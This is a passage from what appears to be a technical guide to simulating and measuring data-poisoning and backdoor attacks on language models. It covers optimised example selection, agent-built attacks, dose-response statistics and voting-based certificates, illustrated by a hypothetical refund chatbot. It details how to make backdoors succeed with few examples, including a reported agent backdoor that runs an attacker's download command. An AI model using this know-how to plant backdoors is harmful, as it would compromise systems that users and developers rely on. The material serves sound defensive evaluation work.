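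A common shortcut is to give each example an influence score. The developer uses the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the weights would affect its output, to estimate how much each example would help the attack, then picks the examples with the highest total score. Muhamed and colleagues identify two sources of error in this approximation. The score for a single example may be wrong because it describes the model at one point in training, and the weights keep changing. Even if every score were accurate, their sum might not match the effect of the whole set, since some examples are redundant and others work only in combination.

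Their refusal experiment shows how large the second problem can be. They built a set one example at a time, each time adding the one that helped most in a real training run. The best set built this way had a success rate of 0 percent with two examples, 33 percent with three and 76 percent with four. The four examples that were strongest individually reached only 49 percent together, and four copies of the single strongest example reached 0 percent. The researchers also expanded the pool for a smaller model from 900 to 50,000 examples. This raised the influence scores of the selected sets, but the attack success rate fell from 36 to 16 percent.

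Other shortcuts avoid influence scores. Xia and colleagues retrained an image classifier ten times, each time replacing the poisoned images that seemed to contribute least. The images they selected matched the success of random ones with only 47 to 75 percent as many. *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did no training during selection. It used an existing image model to group similar candidates and took one from each group, so the selection represented the whole pool. Across six combinations of dataset and attack, success averaged 96.3 percent, beating the best of six alternatives by an average of 4.6 points. This method takes little compute, but it selects images without testing whether the attack works, and good coverage of an image dataset may not help with a chatbot.

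### Fixed recipes, optimisers and AI agents

The simulated attacker can follow a published recipe, use an optimiser to select the examples, or be an AI agent that designs the attack itself. These options require different amounts of resources and let evaluators answer slightly different questions.

A fixed recipe uses a known type of trigger and payload, usually with randomly chosen examples. It takes few resources and is easy to repeat, so it works well for comparing this year's model with last year's. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's *Mithridates* simplifies the recipe further by replacing the realistic backdoor with a "primitive sub-task", an artificial task that a model can learn from very few examples. Settings that made this task harder to learn also made real backdoors harder to plant. But a fixed recipe doesn't change when an attack fails, so it can't show what a persistent attacker would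 achieve.

Muhamed and colleagues built an optimiser called SAILS to solve the search problem directly. It starts with 500 training runs on random sets and uses the results to train a small language model to predict how well any set will work. In each round, this predictor scores 500,000 possible sets, and SAILS tests ten of them, mostly the highest-scoring ones, in real training runs. It then adds the results to the predictor's training data for the next round. SAILS bases its final choice on measured success, so a wrong prediction wastes a training run but does not distort the answer.

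The table compares SAILS with simpler ways of choosing the examples. It covers the small-scale experiments, which used only two to five poisoned examples among 100 or 200 clean ones.

| How the examples were chosen | Training runs | Refusing harmless requests | Giving a destructive command | Agreeing to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, average result | 1,500 | 4% | 39% | 28% |
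| At random, best set | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% |
| By influence score, best set | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% |
| By SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% |
| One at a time, by real training runs | 1,600 to 4,500 | 76% | 97% | 61% |

A developer who tried one random set for the refusal payload would probably have seen a success rate near 4 percent and thought the model was fairly resistant. A better-chosen set of the same size gave 72 percent. Influence scores did no better on average than trying 1,500 random sets and keeping the best. The researchers measured all these rates on prompts they had not used to select the sets. On the selection prompts, the success rate of the best of 1,500 sets would partly reflect luck.

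These differences would probably be smaller at a higher dose, because Muhamed and colleagues deliberately used the smallest dose at which the attack worked, where the choice of examples matters most. In their test on a shopping agent, SAILS reached 91 percent and the best of 750 random sets reached 84 percent. An optimiser is therefore most useful near the dose where an attack starts to work, and adds little once random examples succeed almost every time.

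A weak optimiser can be as misleading as a random choice. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes an attack that uses no trigger and aims to reduce an image classifier's overall accuracy. When the attacker could alter 2.5 percent of the training data, the best earlier method reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent, while the new one reduced it by 14 percent. Anyone who had tested only the earlier method could easily have concluded that poisoning barely affected this kind of model. The comparison is imperfect because the new method required changes to the training algorithm.

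The third kind of attacker is an AI agent that carries out the whole process. *AutoBackdoor* gives a language model agent a topic and a payload, and the agent proposes a trigger and writes the poisoned examples. It reviews each example for up to three rounds, accepting, revising or discarding it. It then chooses the training settings and starts the fine-tuning. With 100 poisoned examples, the process took about 21 minutes and cost roughly 30 cents in computing.

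Li and colleagues added between 10 and 200 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and compared the agent with four fixed recipes. The table shows two of their experiments and, for comparison, a simple recipe that puts an artificial trigger in a fixed position.

| Payload and model | Attacker | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand recommendation, Llama 3.1 8B | Agent | 61% | 66% | 89% | 96% |
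| Brand recommendation, Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed recipe | 52% | 67% | 98% | 99% |
| False claim, Qwen 2.5 7B | Agent | 13% | 23% | 44% | 63% |
| False claim, Qwen 2.5 7B | Fixed recipe | 69% | 63% | 88% | 90% |

The agent was clearly the weaker attacker on Qwen. Li and colleagues write that it outperformed two of the other recipes there with 100 examples, but in their table it scored slightly below both. It did better on a Mistral model, where 50 examples were enough to produce the false claim every time and none of the fixed recipes exceeded 95 percent. It also worked on a commercial model, GPT-4o mini, which recommended the chosen brand in 98 percent of replies after the researchers uploaded 100 of the agent's examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

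The agent's main advantage was that its examples looked ordinary. A GPT-4 judge flagged only 5 to 8 percent of its prompts, compared with nearly all the prompts from the two simplest recipes. The examples look ordinary because the agent revises them by checking whether each one reads naturally and contains the payload. It doesn't receive test results showing whether the trained model produced the payload, so its revisions improve the text rather than the attack success rate. With those results, the agent could change its approach after a failed run, which would make it more like an adaptive attacker, but every revision would then require another training run.

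It makes sense for most developers to start with a fixed recipe, which quickly shows whether the training and scoring work. An agent can then suggest triggers and payloads that the team would not have thought of. The optimiser should get most of the remaining budget, at the dose in the specification. If the specification describes a typical outsider, the random average may be the fairer estimate, since few forum users can run 1,500 training runs on a model like the company's. If it describes the worst case, the developer should report the best attack it found and how many runs that took.

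### Keeping test models out of use

A simulation leaves the developer with dozens of deliberately compromised models, most of which look and perform like the real product. The kettle company's copies would pass its ordinary quality tests, so an engineer looking for the latest version of the chatbot could release one by mistake. The poisoned conversations are just as dangerous, because if someone leaves them in the shared data store, the next routine training run could plant the backdoor in the real chatbot.

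The developer should therefore run the simulation in an isolated environment, with separate storage and no connection to customers or live systems. Li and colleagues say they worked in isolated environments on local or open models, and that they remove sensitive triggers and weights before releasing anything. But their GPT-4o experiments put backdoored models on OpenAI's servers. A developer who uses an outside fine-tuning service needs the provider's permission, and needs to know who can access the model and how to delete it.

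Only the people running the test should have access to the backdoored model, and every copy and download should be logged. Restricting access is difficult because many fine-tuning methods save only a small file of changes to the original model, which is easy to email or mistake for a legitimate update. Chen and colleagues do not distribute their backdoored models or working triggers, but they provide scripts for rebuilding the models in a research setting. They also recommend access controls, auditing and monitoring for abuse when a company offers their defence as a service.

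The company should delete the test models after testing, along with the intermediate versions saved during training, the backups and the poisoned data. Keeping the code, settings and random seeds in restricted storage would let it rebuild a model later if someone questions the result. It should also keep a private list of the triggers and the digital fingerprint of each deleted file. Before every release, a script can compare the new model's fingerprint with the list. That check would miss a test model that someone has compressed or trained further, so the script should also send the new model every trigger on the list and search the replies for the matching payloads.

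## Measuring exposure from the training runs

After the training runs, the kettle company has 30 chatbots and a count of how often each one produced the payload. It can use these counts to estimate how well one attack worked, but it wants to know how well the best permitted attack could work. It cannot observe that directly, so it can only estimate lower and upper bounds.

### Exposure as a function of the dose

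Let *E*(*k*) be the highest attack success rate that any attacker allowed by the specification could reach with at most *k* poisoned examples. In the notation of the search problem,

*E*(*k*) = max *A*(*S*), over every permitted set *S* with |*S*| ≤ *k*,

subject to the same limit on lost clean performance. Training involves chance, so *A*(*S*) here means the average success rate over all the runs the company could do with that set and all the triggered messages it could test. *E*(*k*) never falls as *k* grows, because an attacker with 80 examples can always leave 40 of them out.

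The simulated attacker's true success rate cannot exceed *E*(*k*), but the rate measured on a particular set of runs and test messages can exceed it by chance. The company should therefore report the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate as its lower bound on exposure.

If the team tried many sets and kept the best one, it should retrain on that set with new seeds, test on new messages, and base the estimate only on that second round.

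### Prompts and training runs

Suppose the company trains one chatbot to simulate the employee's attack, sends it 30 triggered messages, and never sees the dummy refund. If the chatbot's true success rate were *p*, the chance of 30 misses in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰, which equals 5 percent when *p* is 9.5 percent. The one-sided 95 percent upper limit on that chatbot's success rate is therefore 9.5 percent.

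That is just below the employee's success threshold of 10 percent. The company would need about 1,170 triggered messages without a refund to push the upper limit low enough that 20 attempts by the accomplice would produce a refund less than 5 percent of the time. The messages also have to vary as much as the accomplice's would, because 30 rewordings of one request provide much less evidence than 30 different requests.

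All of this concerns one chatbot, and a new run with another seed could produce a very different one. If a share *q* of runs would succeed, the chance of three successes in a row is *q*³, which equals 5 percent when *q* is about 37 percent. Three successes in three runs therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, only that *q* is above about 37 percent. After three failures in three runs, *q* could still be as high as about 63 percent. Showing that *q* is at least 90 percent takes 29 successes in a row.

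The table gives invented results for the rival's attack, with 200 triggered messages per chatbot. Under the specification, a run succeeds if the payload appears in at least half the replies.

| Poisoned examples | Replies with the payload, out of 200, in each of five runs | Average | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean twins) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0 of 5 |
| 10 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.1% | 0 of 5 |
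| 20 | 2, 0, 5, 1, 0 | 0.8% | 0 of 5 |
| 40 | 12, 150, 4, 88, 31 | 28.5% | 1 of 5 |
| 80 | 186, 171, 192, 180, 188 | 91.7% | 5 of 5 |
| 400 | 200, 198, 199, 200, 200 | 99.7% | 5 of 5 |

At the rival's dose of 40, the five chatbots' rates ranged from 2 to 75 percent and averaged 28.5 percent. Replies from the same chatbot are not independent evidence about the attack, so we treat each run as one observation. This gives a standard error of 13.7 points and a 95 percent interval from 0 to about 67 percent. Pooling all 1,000 replies would understate the uncertainty, giving a margin of only 3 points. The run-level interval is still rough, because the usual formula assumes a bell-shaped spread and these rates are lopsided. Counting successful runs avoids that assumption. With one success in five, one-sided 95 percent limits put the true share of successful runs above 1 percent and below 66 percent.

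More prompts would hardly help. The variance of the average is approximately

*σ*²(runs) / *R* + *σ*²(replies) / (*R* × *n*),

where *R* is the number of runs, *n* is the number of prompts per run, and the two *σ*² terms are the variance between runs and between replies from one chatbot. Raising *n* shrinks only the second term, which is already tiny here. With 2,000 messages per chatbot, the margin of error would stay at about 38 points. With 20 runs and the same spread, it would fall to about 14.

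A run only counts as a new observation if the team repeats everything that chance could affect. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), a study of how much accuracy models lose to backdoor defences, treats a complete rerun of the poisoning, the clean twin and the defence as one observation. It also found that giving a twin the same seed as its poisoned partner did not narrow the confidence intervals, because the two models still ended up different. Matching the seeds takes no extra compute, but a developer should not expect it to reduce the number of runs needed. The study used image classifiers, and a lightly fine-tuned chatbot might stay closer to its twin.

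Measuring clean performance also requires repeated runs. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of an image dataset and trained 11 pairs of models. The poisoned models were on average 2.06 points less accurate than their unpoisoned counterparts, with a 95 percent interval of 1.90 to 2.23. A developer who tolerates a drop of 2 points could easily have reached the wrong conclusion from a single pair. Mismatched training settings can distort the comparison as much as chance. In tests of another attack, changing only the schedule that lowers the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, raised the accuracy of unpoisoned models from 91.5 to 94.2 percent.

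### The dose-response curve

Plotting the success rate against the dose gives a *dose-response curve*. In the invented results, the curve is almost flat up to 20 examples, climbs steeply, and flattens again after 80. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured the steep part of a real curve. The 1.5-billion-parameter model classified user prompts as malicious or harmless, and the payload was to call a malicious prompt harmless. Lelle added poisoned examples to 546 clean ones, trained three models at each dose from 15 to 24, and tested each model on 60 triggered prompts.

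| Poisoned examples | Average success | Standard deviation across three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31% | 9 points |
| 17 | 39% | 8 points |
| 19 | 56% | 6 points |
| 20 | 73% | 17 points |
| 21 | 79% | 16 points |
| 22 | 69% | 22 points |
| 23 | 92% | 2 points |
| 24 | 94% | 6 points |

An earlier sweep, with one run at each of six doses, had found 2 percent at 10 examples and 100 percent at 25, with no results in between, so the team could not tell a sudden jump from a gradual climb. Starting with a few widely spaced doses is still sensible, because it helps the team decide where to concentrate the repeated runs.

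The average dips at 22 examples, although exposure cannot fall as the dose rises. Chance easily explains the dip, since a 95 percent interval around the 69 percent average would run from about 15 percent to the maximum. Lelle attributes the wide spread in the middle of the curve to which examples each run drew. That may be right, but each new seed also changed the starting weights and the order of the data, so the experiment cannot separate the three effects. The kettle company could do so by training on one set of examples with several seeds, and on several sets with one seed.

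The *minimum effective dose* is the smallest dose that reaches a chosen success rate *τ*:

*k*\*(*τ*) = min { *k* : *E*(*k*) ≥ *τ* }.

Exposure depends heavily on the threshold *τ*. Lelle identifies three thresholds: 15 examples for an effect distinguishable from noise, 19 for success about half the time, and 23 for success above 90 percent. The accomplice can keep asking, so 15 examples are enough, while the rival needs closer to 19.

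A developer could instead define the threshold relative to the curve's maximum, but the result may be quite different. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports curves for three text datasets at poison doses of 0.5 to 10 percent. On IMDB film reviews, attack success was close to 100 percent once 1 or 2 percent of the data was poisoned. On hate speech, it rose from 0 to only about 60 percent, mostly before the 5 percent dose. An attacker would need less poison to reach half of that maximum, about 30 percent, than to reach an absolute threshold of 50 percent.

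The curve also applies to only one attack and one training setup. With 25 poisoned examples, Lelle's main attack succeeded every time, but the average success rate was 79 percent with a different trigger and 53 percent with the original trigger when fine-tuning could adjust fewer weights.

The smallest dose at which a simulated attack works is an upper limit on the true minimum effective dose, since a better attacker might need less poison. Failures at lower doses do not establish a lower limit. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250, so its threshold is somewhere between the two, but another attack might have worked with 50.

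### The resistance point in Mithridates

The artificial, easily learned task in *Mithridates* may supply the missing lower limit on how much poison a realistic backdoor needs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that any such backdoor should need more than this task does.

The audit tool overlays an artificial pattern on 5 percent of an input, which is large for a trigger, and assigns the input a fixed label. It trains 27 models with poison doses that rise exponentially from 0.001 to 1 percent of the data, and measures the success rate, which is how often each model gives that label when the pattern is present. The resistance point is the inflection point of the curve of success rate against dose, where the rise begins to slow. For simplicity, the researchers instead use the dose whose success rate lies midway between the lowest and highest.

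The paper's formula for the midpoint takes half the difference between the highest and lowest rates, which equals the midpoint only if the lowest rate is zero. In a task with two labels, a clean model might already give the chosen label 50 percent of the time. If poisoning can raise that rate to 100 percent, the midpoint is 75 percent, but the formula gives 25 percent, which the clean model already exceeds.

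The table shows the resistance points before and after the search for better training settings. The counts in brackets follow from the size of each dataset.

| Dataset | Resistance point before | Resistance point after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.035% (21) | 0.120% (72) | 2.2 points |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 0.031% (50) | 0.121% (197) | 1.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 0.006% (3) | 0.032% (16) | 2.8 points |
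| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 0.004% (51) | 0.010% (128) | 3.3 points |
| RTE (pairs of sentences) | 0.402% (10) | 1.566% (39) | 1.3 points |

The paper's text gives the first FashionMNIST figure as 0.27 percent, but 0.035 percent fits the reported 3.4-fold improvement. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude from the percentages that the complex tasks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, were easier to poison. But ImageNet does not look easier by count, since it needed about as many poisoned images as CelebA and five times as many poisoned examples as RTE.

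Larger gains in resistance greatly reduced accuracy. Raising CIFAR-10's resistance point about ninefold lowered accuracy by 15 points, and raising it about a hundredfold lowered accuracy by 42 points.

To check whether the easy task sets a floor, the researchers ran four more realistic attacks on CIFAR-10. These needed 3 to 43 times as much poison as the easy task, and the better settings multiplied their resistance points by 2.7 to 3.7. The results support the claim, but they cover only four attacks on one image dataset, with a network far smaller than a chatbot. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that 73 percent of defences had been tested only on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It also found that methods that worked on MNIST often failed on ImageNet.

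The argument for the floor has two weak points. First, it assumes that a trigger covering more than 5 percent of the input would be pointless, because a patch of that size could fool an unmodified image classifier without any poisoning. A chatbot may have no equivalent weakness. The kettle company's accomplice could type a whole sentence as a trigger, and the poisoning would be worth the effort if no sentence of that length persuaded the clean chatbot to approve a refund. Second, the floor is based on randomly chosen examples, and Muhamed and colleagues found that a well-chosen set can succeed far more often than a random one of the same size. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) concerns backdoors planted with a single example, so the floor for very simple models may be as low as one.

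Later work adds support for the other main claim in *Mithridates*, that ordinary training settings affect resistance. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, noticed that the published test of one strong attack on federated learning sharply lowered the honest participants' learning rate when the attack began. When they held that rate constant instead, the attack's success afterwards fell by about 42 percent and the backdoor faded up to 79 percent sooner, though ordinary accuracy also fell by as much as 9.7 percent. The original test had therefore overstated the attack's strength. These results don't test whether another backdoor could work at a lower dose than the easy task needs, so a resistance point is still only an informed estimate of the lowest workable dose.

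### Upper bounds from models that vote

A guarantee requires a proof that covers attacks nobody has tried. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained such a proof by changing how the system is trained. Their method splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and decides every answer by a vote among the models. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding an example never moves the others. An inserted example therefore reaches only one model and can change at most one vote.

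Suppose the kettle company used this method for refund decisions, where the only answers are "refuse", "approve" and "pass to a person". It divides its 10,000 conversations among 250 small models, about 40 each. For one customer's message, 180 models vote to refuse, 50 to approve and 20 to pass it on. The proof assumes the worst case, that one poisoned conversation gives the attacker complete control of a model's vote. The attacker's most efficient plan is to turn "refuse" votes into "approve" votes, because each switch narrows the 130-vote gap by 2.

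After 65 insertions the vote is 115 to 115, so the result depends on the tie rule. Levine and Feizi number the possible answers in advance and give a tie to the lower number. The number of changes that certainly cannot alter the answer is

*r* = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, the brackets mean rounding down, and *t* is 0 if the winner would keep a tie and 1 if it would lose one. If "refuse" has the lower number, *r* is 65. If "approve" does, *r* is 64.

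The method counts insertions and deletions, so rewriting a conversation counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, which may affect two different models. Either tie rule therefore protects this answer against only 32 rewritten conversations. Each of the rival's threads also counts as two changes, because the company draws a fixed number of forum threads and each of the rival's displaces a genuine one.

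These guarantees, or certificates, give an upper bound on exposure. The company runs the voting system on a sample of triggered messages and counts those whose harmless answer is certified against *k* changes. No choice of *k* changes can produce the payload on those messages, so the attack success rate on the sample cannot exceed the share of messages not counted. The bound covers every way of writing the poisoned examples, but only for the trigger in the sample. To protect against unknown triggers, the company would have to compute a certificate for each message as it arrives.

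The trigger must also have no effect on models trained without the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states this assumption. If a phrase misleads models trained on clean data, the vote will be wrong before any attack, and the certificate will apply to a wrong answer.

The method tolerates more poison when each model learns well from its small part of the data. Levine and Feizi certified at least half the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, but against only 20 on a set of traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10. Nine is more than the three images at which an ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached its resistance point. The comparison is loose because the nine refers to images without triggers, but both figures could be right because they describe different systems. A certificate for 250 voting models does not apply to a single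 chatbot trained on all 10,000 of the company's conversations.

Later methods have improved the certificates. For example, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several models, in a controlled way. Such improvements may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient models already comes within a constant factor of the best protection any method could give. Whether or not the conjecture is true, even a unanimous vote of 250 models tolerates only 125 insertions, far below the employee's 300 rewritten conversations. Certifying against 600 changes would take at least 1,200 models, each trained on about eight conversations.

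### Why voting does not yet suit large language models

Splitting the data among hundreds of models is impractical when one model takes months to train, and each model would learn from only a fraction of the text. The proof also assumes a single choice from a short list, while a chatbot writes one token after another. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, explain that a certificate for the tenth token assumes the first nine stay the same, so it no longer holds if an attacker changes the second. The models could vote on whole replies instead, but they would phrase the same answer in many ways and split the vote.

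Ghitu and Wicker respond by asking only whether an attacker can force a particular harmful reply, since other changes often don't matter. In the refund vote, 66 insertions could change the result to "approve", which already has 50 votes. Forcing an answer that no model had chosen would take about 90. Their method calculates this larger number, first for single tokens and then for phrases.

The largest experiment split 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the typical test case, an attacker would have to alter the data in at least 249 places, about 0.5 percent of the examples, to make the assistant call a different tool. The maximum possible with a vote among 500 models is 250. The system chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent before fine-tuning. On one graphics processor,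 a response took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running enough processors in parallel could remove most of the delay, but the company would still have to pay for 500 models to answer each question.

The certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning or for training on human preferences. All 500 models started from the same base model, so a backdoor in that model would influence every vote. Ghitu and Wicker also list triggered backdoors among the threats that need further research. For now, certificates are most useful for high-stakes decisions such as refunds, where a developer can limit the answers to a short list.

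### The gap between the bounds

The same paper shows how far apart the two bounds can be. Ghitu and Wicker ran an existing attack that poisoned 10 percent of a preference dataset, testing it against a single model and against a vote of 20 models. In the case with the highest success rate, the attack succeeded 48.9 percent of the time against the single model and 5.7 percent against the vote. Twenty models cannot certify anything beyond about ten changes to the dataset, so with 10 percent of it poisoned, the certified upper bound was 100 percent. The voting system's exposure was therefore between about 6 and 100 percent. The low measured rate might mean that voting protects against poisoning, or only that nobody had designed this attack to beat a vote.

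The kettle company's ordinary chatbot has no certificates, so the upper bound is always 100 percent. At 80 poisoned examples this hardly matters, because the lower bound from the five runs is 88 percent. At the rival's dose of 40, the lower bound on the average success rate is close to zero, so the company knows almost nothing about its exposure. Reporting only the measured 28.5 percent would hide this uncertainty.

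Moving the refund decision to the voting models would help. Suppose that 170 of 200 triggered requests get a "refuse" certified against 20 insertions. An attack of that size could then succeed on at most the other 30 requests, which is 15 percent of the sample, or about 20 percent after allowing for the choice of messages. If the best simulated attack has a lower bound of 2 percent, the company can report that its exposure to 20 inserted conversations is between 2 and 20 percent. A stronger simulated attack could raise the lower figure, and better certificates could reduce the upper one. The company has to judge where in that range its true exposure lies, based partly on how hard the simulated attacker tried.

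## What published simulations have found about dose, model size and later training

Most developers have to rely on other people's experiments on smaller models to study attacks on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from web text. The results are mostly consistent about the dose and the effect of model size, but much less consistent about whether a backdoor survives later training.

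### From a percentage to a count

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. For example, Zhang and colleagues, in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), gave their attacker 0.1 percent of the pretraining text. If that share were necessary, larger models would be safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to poison more documents. A common rule is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which means 12 billion tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 260 billion for a 13-billion-parameter model. At about 1,700 tokens per document, 0.1 percent is roughly 7,000 documents for the small model and 155,000 for the large one.

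But Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so poisoning 0.1 percent of the data always meant the same number of poisoned documents. Their results could not show whether the percentage or the number mattered. Telling them apart required varying the amount of clean text while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed.

In a joint October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text, for eight combinations of model and dataset. They tested each combination with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents placed at random points in the data, and ran each setup with three seeds, for a total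 of 72 models.

The payload was random text, which the models were supposed to produce after the trigger while otherwise writing normally. The researchers chose this payload because they could measure it during pretraining, before the models had learned to answer questions. They compared the perplexity of the models' output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for random text, and an increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was visibly degraded.

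The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500. In the successful attacks, perplexity had risen by more than 200 at the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and a far smaller share of the largest model's. If the attack had required a constant percentage of training tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed more than 20 times as many documents as the smallest one.

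"Near-constant" is a loose description, because a threshold somewhere between 100 and 250 documents could differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5. The charts Anthropic published with the study also show some variation. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by at least 400 in the others. The attack began to work after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the smallest model and about 100 to 125 in the two largest, so larger models may have needed slightly fewer.

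In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues tested a different payload, a switch from English to German. They took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training with between 0.1 and 5 percent of the data poisoned. Runs with the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, whatever the percentage. However, the model needed more examples when many of them appeared in the same batch. The researchers suspect that the backdoor requires a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned data. A developer who saves time by packing all the poison into a few batches could therefore overestimate the dose that a real attacker needs.

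### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, with a payload of complying with harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. They increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran each setting five times. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

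*A* = 0.86 × *n*^(−*w*), where *w* = 0.86^*k*.

Here *A* is the attack success rate, *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* is the number of poisoned examples. As *k* grows, *w* shrinks towards zero and *A* approaches 86 percent. According to the formula, a success rate of 50 percent takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. If the attack required the same percentage of poisoned examples in both datasets, the larger one would need 1,700. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the results about as well, so it would be risky to use this one for much larger datasets.

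The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. With the German payload, the success rate passed 80 percent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The learning rate had a larger effect than the amount of data. On the smallest dataset, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. A developer whose proxy trains at a different learning rate from the real model could easily get the wrong threshold, even with the right number of poisoned examples.

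*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, April 2026) reported that a small and roughly constant number of examples was also enough to backdoor the kind of safety classifier that Anthropic uses to screen for dangerous requests.

UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, a short announcement of the joint study, concludes that poisoning could be more feasible than people had believed. Anthropic is more cautious about what this means for attackers, arguing that their main difficulty is getting any document into the training data, rather than producing enough of them. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. The finding removes one reason to think large models are safe, but it does not show that anyone can get the 250 documents into the training data.

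### When only the model's size changes

In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, larger models were generally also trained on more clean data, so the results cannot isolate the effect of size. A larger model might learn the backdoor from fewer examples, while the extra clean text weakens the backdoor. Two later studies held the data fixed and changed only the model.

Lelle's May 2026 study concerns LoRA adapters, small sets of additional weights that people train and share to customise a large model. In the earlier results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the attack became reliable (above 90 percent success) at 23 poisoned examples. Lelle repeated the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, with the same task and trigger.

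| Poisoned examples | Average success, 1.5 billion parameters | Average success, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% (one run) | 26% |
| 7 | Not tested | 66% |
| 10 | 2% (one run) | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 23 | 92% | Not tested |

The reliable threshold for the larger model was a dose of 15. The next lower dose was 10, so the true threshold could be anywhere from 11 to 15, well below 23. The larger model was also slightly more accurate on ordinary prompts, so poor performance did not reveal the backdoor. At the lowest dose, the attack succeeded 3, 15 and 58 percent of the time in the three runs on the larger model.

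In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether poisoned web text could backdoor an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The payload was a command that would download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. The attacker could not alter any later stage of training.

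All three models then went through clean training to turn them from text predictors into agents. They first learned from about 150,000 examples of tool use, general tasks and safe replies. They then went through preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check.

Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger: a rare string of characters that someone would have to place where the agent would read it, and ordinary text that could occur naturally in a user's request. For each kind, they used about 1,000 test prompts, drew 32 replies per prompt, and counted a prompt as a success if the payload appeared in at least one reply. The table gives averages over three seeds for the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents.

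| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After all training | Range across seeds after all training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0–3.6% |
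| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |

After all training, average attack success rose with model size for both triggers. The evidence is strongest for the ordinary trigger at 4 billion parameters, where the worst seed had a higher success rate than the best seed of either smaller model. For the rare string, the ranges overlap heavily, and three seeds are too few to say how steep the increase is.

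The attack looks stronger when it is scored on the best of 32 replies than on a single reply. The 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload in 51 percent of individual replies with the ordinary trigger and in 1.8 percent with the rare string. The best-of-32 figures are more relevant to an attacker who gets many chances, like the kettle company's accomplice. Models trained without the poison never produced the command.

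These results are compatible with the near-constant count. Souly et al. increased model size and clean data together and found that the number of poisoned documents needed changed little. When Lelle and Hu et al. increased only model size, the attacks became more effective. The simplest explanation is that larger models learn a backdoor from fewer examples, while additional clean text weakens it slightly, so the two effects roughly cancel. Souly et al. suggest something similar, but nobody has varied model size and clean data independently over a wide enough range to confirm it.

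### What later training removes

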